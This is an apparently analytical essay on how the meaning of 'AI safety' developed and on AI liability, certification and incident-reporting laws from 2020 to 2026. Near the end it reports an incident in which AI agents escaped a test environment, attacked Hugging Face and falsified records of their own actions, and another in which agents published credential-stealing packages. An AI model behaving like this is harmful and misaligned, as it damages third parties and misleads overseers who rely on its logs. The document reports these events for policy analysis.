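Fearnley and Habli give almost the opposite account. They argue that people have stretched the engineers' traditional definition of safety, and they call this "concept creep", a term from the psychologist Nick Haslam. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by children against weaker children. Its meaning later spread horizontally, to different things such as adults shunning a colleague, and vertically, to milder things such as a single unkind act.

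They say the meaning of "safety" has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include milder effects on mental health, such as anxiety caused by social media. They think this happened largely because AI can do new kinds of harm, and they take no position on whether the expansion is progress.

One benefit is that developers have to say which harms they mean. Engineers in some industries already write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case for a chatbot could state whether it covers misinformation or emotional dependence. Scherer's agency could have used such documents to decide whether to certify a system.

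Defining AI safety broadly makes the term vague. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include nearly every value. The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the agency that prevents injuries at work responsible for discrimination and lay-offs too.

The direction of the creep depends on the starting point. Existential risk is a late addition if the baseline is the engineering standard IEC 61508, but if the baseline is Yampolskiy's 2011 paper, it was there from the start and the robot with the wet mop was added later. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they compare safety in general with AI safety. Most of the statements about AI that they quote date from 2020 or later, so the quotations show how far apart the two meanings are but little about how "AI safety" changed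 during the 2010s.

### What 383 papers can show

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to settle the field's scope by counting papers. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, for papers that contained a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word about building or using systems. They completed the search on 1 November 2023. They also followed the citations of 11 influential works, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the research priorities of 2015.

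The search produced 2,666 papers from databases and 117 from citations. Screening the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, left 383 papers, or about 14%. Each had to be mainly about AI, include a clear need for safe AI in its motivation, and be useful beyond a single application.

They then sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. From most to least common, these were:

1. noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data;
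2. lack of monitoring, including systems whose workings nobody can inspect;
3. badly specified systems;
4. lack of control, including goals that do not match people's preferences;
5. unsafe exploration;
6. deliberate attacks on a system;
7. conditions that change over time;
8. undesirable behaviour, such as an agent tampering with its own reward.

The last and smallest group of papers was directly about extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They feared that a narrower image of the field would drive away researchers who doubt predictions of extinction and turn them against safety measures in general.

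Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's count is good evidence that much research helps to make AI safe, but weaker evidence about who called their work AI safety. A statistician who makes a classifier "robust" to bad labels, for example, may never have used the term. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out the online forums where much of the work on existential risk appears, and included few papers that had not been peer reviewed. They infer that AI safety has roots in engineering largely because the two fields' problems are similar, but two groups could also have met similar problems independently.

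An earlier history, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), compared three fields and traced each to a different fear. It traced AI safety to the fear of extinction. Research on fairness in machine learning grew out of concern about inequality, strengthened by a journalistic investigation of software used in bail decisions. The third field, on machines that work with or around people, came out of robotics and the study of accidents.

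On this account, the engineering tradition is real but belongs mainly to the third field, which includes driverless cars. This fits the documents from before 2015 better than the view that AI safety grew solely out of safety engineering. The name came from people worried about superintelligence, and much of the work that others later called AI safety came from elsewhere.

### Funding, forums and ideology

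In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities of the community around existential risk: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforced one another with the help of large donations, many connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. For example, a student might learn about the risk on a forum, get career advice from the same community, and win a prize judged by its members.

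Ahmed and colleagues concluded that AI safety practitioners were generally interested in preventing long-term catastrophes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found the opposite emphasis, partly because they searched journal databases, where people worry about problems such as mislabelled data, while Ahmed and colleagues started with the forums, where people worry about catastrophe. Both findings can be correct, since the studies looked at different people.

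In the same journal that year, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote a history of the ideas behind attempts to build AGI. They used the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority). They traced these movements to early twentieth-century eugenics, and argued that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability for present harm.

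Part of this ancestry is well documented. Bostrom helped found a transhumanist association in 1998, and Yudkowsky took part in transhumanist mailing lists. But defenders of the movements objected that the acronym lumps together people who disagree, and some compared the argument to a conspiracy theory. The acronym covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want to stop it. Häggström likewise treats those who want to speed up AI as a third party, without whom the quarrel between ethics and safety makes little sense.

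The origin of an idea also does not determine whether it is true. Wiener's warning about machines did not depend on any hope of improving the human species. Gebru and Torres recommended that researchers stop trying to build AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which engineers know how to test. Yampolskiy had recommended much the same in 2011 because he feared superintelligence.

### A definition that covers every harm

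The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini are mainly interested in what the term "AI safety" ought to mean. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They compare this with two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophes caused by future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

They argue first that only the broad definition explains why the field's usual subjects belong together. Much safety research experiments on existing models and would be useful even if no catastrophe was coming. Different harms can also share a cause, as when a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. The engineering definition has the opposite fault of excluding Bostrom's arguments about the goals of superintelligent machines.

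Their second argument is practical. They imagine three research communities, one for each definition. The first chooses projects and expert advisers by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two do the same but ignore everything outside their definitions, so they will miss some of the best opportunities. If preventing catastrophe is the best use of money, the first community will still fund it.

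This argument is less persuasive than it looks, because it depends on the first community knowing which projects prevent the most harm. Häggström and Whittaker would give very different answers to that question, and calling both their subjects "safety" would not resolve the disagreement. A smaller field may also achieve more because its members agree on their goals. Still, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's call for AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams could help in practice if both teams are examining the same training data.

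Their definition is meant to include every harm, but it leaves out much of what tort lawyers do about harm. They regard accountability as mainly a matter of justice for people already harmed, and so as largely outside AI safety unless it also prevents harm. Damages that make a company more careful would count, as would Scherer's certification tests. His fund for victims of insolvent defendants would not count if it only compensated people. Vladeck's first reason for strict liability, that an innocent victim should not bear the loss, would also fall outside the field.

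### Counting co-authors

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 computer science conferences, held between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They counted a paper as mixed if it matched keywords from both lists.

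| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors (20,690) | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors of two or more papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors in the last group who had co-written a paper. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

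These figures seem to leave out the mixed authors. If 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, there are 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 such links for every link between the communities. The same calculation gives 2.14 for ethics. The overall share is then

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%,

which is exactly the published figure. The headline result therefore appears to describe only the half of regular authors who had kept entirely to one side.

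The separation within that half is real. If its members had chosen partners at random, only about half of their links would have stayed within one community. But the "mixed" label probably exaggerates how many people cross over, because a person gets the label by using just one keyword from the other list, and people who write more papers have more chances to use one.

The authors also warn that the connection between the safety and ethics communities is fragile, because 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration has little to do with that division. The distances between authors are more informative. Only 16.9% of pairs from opposite sides were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

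*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea of a divide, though a somewhat different one, between technical researchers and others in AI safety and ethics. The study surveyed 93 researchers in the two fields and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did and tended to place less value on studies of human subjects. The respondents had an average of 4.4 years' experience, so few could have described from memory how the field began. The paper dates the formal development of both fields to the mid-2010s, based on earlier literature.

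Lawyers are hard to find in any of these counts. Roytburg and Miller class the search for legal responsibility as ethics. That would include Weil's proposal for punitive damages, although he designed it to prevent catastrophes. They also leave out law journals, where Calo, Vladeck and Scherer published their work on AI.

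## 2020–2026: which liability and certification proposals became law

Between 2020 and 2026, lawmakers adopted only some of the ideas of the 2010s. The European Union (EU) extended product liability to software, so its makers are liable for defects even if nobody was careless. Three American states required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Scherer had proposed in 2016 that developers get lighter liability in return for certification. Bills that offered this, or lighter liability in return for publishing information, did not pass.

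### Software becomes a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson dated 4 December 2026, still gave that date.

Under the new rules, software counts as a product whether it is stored in a machine or runs in the cloud. The cyclist knocked down by a delivery robot that had learned to cut across a cycle lane could therefore sue the company that supplied the navigation program as well as the robot's manufacturer. If both were liable, she could recover her whole loss from either. She could not sue volunteers who had given away open-source code, but a company that built their code into its product would be liable for faults in the code.

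The manufacturer could no longer escape liability by showing that the robot learned the behaviour after the sale, provided the fault lay in software the manufacturer still controlled. A manufacturer keeps that control for as long as it can send updates. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. In Europe, this largely resolves Scherer's worry that a court might treat a machine's experience as a superseding cause.

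The manufacturer still has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. This may matter for neural networks, which even experts understand poorly, though it should not help a company that could have found the defect by testing.

The biggest changes concern proof:

1. The cyclist presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court then orders the company to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets.
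2. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It presumes the same if the robot broke a compulsory safety rule, for example by lacking records that the law requires.
3. If the case is still excessively difficult after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect was likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works.
4. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

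Under the old rules, with injuries worth €20,000 and costs of €30,000 on each side, she needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. Suppose that disclosure cuts her own costs to €10,000 and the easier standard of proof raises her chance from 50% to 70%. She can then expect

0.7 × €20,000 − 0.3 × €40,000 = €2,000.

She now has a reason to sue, but only just.

Under the directive, a product is also not defective merely because a better one exists. This should ease Marchant and Lindor's worry that cars would be compared with slightly improved versions.

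The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) predicted modest effects. Its estimates for the wider scope and easier proof total €0.35 million to €65.7 million a year in extra compensation. The higher figure is about 15 cents per person in the EU. The Commission made these estimates two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to claims over chatbots.

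### From the expert group to the directive

The European Commission named three sources for this law: the 2018 review of the old directive, its 2020 White Paper and its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. The directive includes several of the group's 2019 recommendations, among them liability for faulty updates and a presumption against companies that withhold evidence. The law grew out of the lawyers' debate about robots and products, and none of its provisions depends on fears of superintelligence.

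The directive would also do little about the disasters that worried Bostrom. A company is not liable if it neither placed the product on the European market nor put it into service there, which would probably protect an American laboratory whose unreleased model broke into computers in Europe. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. If the liable companies are insolvent, countries can choose whether to compensate victims through funds similar to those Scherer had suggested.

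A directive also takes full effect only when each country writes it into national law. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so by June 2026, and ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland still had no draft in December. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but victims there generally cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

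Britain, which has left the EU, may follow. On 8 October 2026 its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), and the commission expects to report in late 2027. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had asked for a review of liability for AI.

### The AI liability directive

The product directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not help the rejected mortgage applicant in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example, because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive that could have helped in such cases.

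The applicant would still have had to prove that the bank was at fault, for example by showing that it had broken a rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The court could then have presumed that this fault caused the algorithm's decision, unless the bank proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

In October 2020 the European Parliament approved a complete draft law that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI liability in Europe* (2022). The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) instead left strict liability and compulsory insurance for later review. Consumer groups and academics had strongly supported both measures in the Commission's public consultation, but most businesses that replied thought strict liability disproportionate.

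In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an obstacle. The Commission argued that clearer rules would help victims and encourage businesses to use AI. It rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof because it feared that this would hold back innovation.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its AI liability proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It published the formal notice in October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Bertuzzi's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (2025) reports that Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly in December not to challenge the decision in court.

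Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, blamed lobbying and accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies that were terrified of being held accountable, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. An industry trade association welcomed the withdrawal and wanted existing rules simplified too. The announcement came just after a summit in Paris at which the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI.

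These pressures may explain the timing, but the proposal had other weaknesses. The legal scholar Cristina Frattone points out in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) that its prospects were poor before the summit. Its key terms were vague, and it left each country to define fault. Parliament's consumer protection committee called it premature and unnecessary in May 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

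The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Without it, however, 27 national systems of liability remain. Frattone thought victims had lost more than companies, since companies would have needed advice on each country's law either way.

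The Commission dated the preparatory work for the failed proposal to 2018, when it founded its expert group, so that proposal is as clearly linked to the 2010s as the successful one. In *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, Micallef Grimaud (2026) goes back to Parliament's 2017 robotics resolution and describes an inversion in which the EU began with liability and ended up relying mostly on rules that apply before anyone is harmed.

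### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have had to decide, without a new law to guide them, whether AI software is a product. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the app's characters. The company replied that the app was a service and that the US Constitution protected its output as speech.

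In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. American courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products, so Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Garcia had alleged that the app was defective because it did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the app's output was speech.

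The distinction between design and expression is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a kettle. Developers change what a chatbot writes by changing how they train it, so its tendency to agree with a despairing user could count as either. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, presents the core issue as whether the language model itself is defective. Conway's ruling, however, concerned the app and decided only whether the claims could proceed. The case settled before anyone had to prove a defect, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

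A bigger test is under way in San Francisco, where a court has grouped together twelve cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT. The lawyers' request to combine them described eight of the cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts because OpenAI rushed it to market and designed it to please its users. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that the families were still pursuing the cases around the start of December 2026.

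If the plaintiffs are right, the fault is of a kind that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. A system that learns to win users' approval can score well while harming them. Lawyers would call this a design defect. The families may still find it harder to prove causation than Mrs Arnold would if a driverless car hit her, because a suicide usually has more than one cause.

Recent cases against social media companies give them some encouragement. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, because substantial evidence showed that Instagram's design features were to blame regardless of its content. The companies had relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Meta expects to win on appeal, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*.

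Companies have other defences even if a chatbot is a product. Any claim against a manufacturer is harder to make when the harm came from a deliberate crime. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

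*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early victories in suits like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, or that plaintiffs' lawyers may "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Lawsuits seem unlikely to destroy companies as rich as Google, but a small developer might not survive even a suit it would eventually win.

Judge Conway based her conclusion about products on cases about video games, social media and the Lyft taxi app. She did not rely on the articles about robots that Vladeck, Hubbard and others wrote in the 2010s. Her approach resembles theirs because they all started from the same product liability law.

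### Blaming the machine

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If a warehouse robot learned not to slow down near people and injured someone, its maker could not argue that the robot acted on its own. The maker could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the robot would learn, because the law keeps the ordinary defences about causation and foreseeability.

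Like the British principles of robotics, AB 316 treats humans, not robots, as responsible agents, though the principles do not appear to have influenced the law. AB 316 keeps people and companies answerable, whereas electronic personality might have made them less so.

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. This would settle the question that Garcia's case left open.

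A year later, senators were still arguing for liability, now as a way to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by members of both parties for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, which they argued would give companies more incentive to stop such attacks. This proposal applied the lawyers' remedy to Bostrom's problem of machines that escape control, though liability works only if the companies can afford to pay.

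### Lighter liability for certified developers

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, came closest to Scherer's scheme. The state would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against claims for injury and property damage. Supporters thought private bodies could hire experts and revise their standards faster than a government agency. One objection is that developers would have chosen and paid their own certifiers, who might have competed by being lenient.

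The bill offered less incentive to seek certification than Scherer's Act, because it would have left uncertified developers under ordinary law instead of making them strictly liable. The company that sells software for electricity networks shows the difference. Suppose that its uncertified software has a 10% chance each year of causing a $20 million accident, and that victims manage to prove negligence three times in ten. The company can expect to pay

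0.10 × 0.3 × $20 million = $600,000 a year.

If certification lowers the chance of an accident to 6%, and victims of certified software win only one time in ten, it can expect to pay

0.06 × 0.1 × $20 million = $120,000 a year.

It saves $480,000, compared with $1.64 million under Scherer's scheme. Victims would also do worse, since they would bear $1.08 million of the $1.2 million in expected harm.

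SB 813 stalled in the state Senate in 2025. The bill most resembles the proposal in Scherer's article, but it probably derives more directly from "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and companies choose among them. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this for AI safety in 2019.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would not have required a certifier. It covered AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. Developers would have been immune from lawsuits over the system's errors if they published enough about its design and limitations and had not been reckless. Lummis argued that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give, and that they could check it better if they knew a system's weaknesses.

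That is reasonable when a doctor can spot the error, but otherwise immunity would make the doctor a "moral crumple zone", like the operator of Uber's test car. A patient might also get no compensation if the doctor had taken reasonable care. Congress has not passed this bill either, and it only broadly resembles the limited immunity that Calo proposed in 2011.

### Safety plans and incident reports

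People worried about catastrophe had more success with duties that apply before harm occurs. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them.

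The bill's supporters linked it to the earlier debate about long-term risk. A sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk, co-sponsored it. Stuart Russell, who had led work on the 2015 research priorities, and Elon Musk both urged the state to adopt it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Critics feared it would drive developers out of California and discourage companies from releasing models openly.

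Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size rather than how people used them, and so might miss smaller models that were dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Other governments have since adopted similar measures.

| Measure | Main duties for the largest developers | Status in December 2026 |
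|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks; report serious incidents | In force since 2024, with duties phased in |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
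| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Form an internal safety team; hire an outside auditor | Voluntary, with a deadline of 31 December 2026 |

The EU AI Act also regulates high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and requires an assessment before a company sells such a system. Documents link these rules to the Commission's 2020 White Paper. Legislators added the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT.

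An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of these laws. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that roughly 1,200 AI agents were involved, of which 700 took part in the attack. Some agents falsified the records of their own actions. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible.

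OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to European regulators, but it is unclear whether European law required this. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, and none were damaged. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act may also not apply to models that developers use only internally, although the incident also involved OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

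LawAI points out that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials.

California's law has a similar gap. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls only if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is difficult to judge. The law's general threshold for a catastrophe is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore escape and attack another company without its developer having to tell the state.

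LawAI recommends that developers report escapes, autonomous cyberattacks and thefts of unreleased models even if no one is hurt, and that the state gain the power to investigate. Newsom has ordered officials to propose a broader definition of reportable incidents. Broader reporting would help in the situation people like Bostrom feared most, where a harmless accident is a warning and the next one may be too large to put right. It would also cover testing inside companies, which Scherer's Act largely left out.

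### Outside auditors

Illinois became the first state to require regular independent audits of large developers when it passed SB 315 in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The federal government has instead relied on promises. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September, and Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

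These audits resemble Scherer's voluntary certification by a government agency, but there is no documented link. Illinois makes its audits compulsory, while the Accord depends on companies honoring their commitments. An auditor can find a company's procedures in order without showing that its next model is safe, and researchers still cannot test reliably for goal alignment.

Unlike Yampolskiy's proposed review boards, none of the measures in the table requires developers to get permission before they begin research. The new American laws apply only to a few large companies, so they avoid McGinnis's problem of having to inspect every garage.
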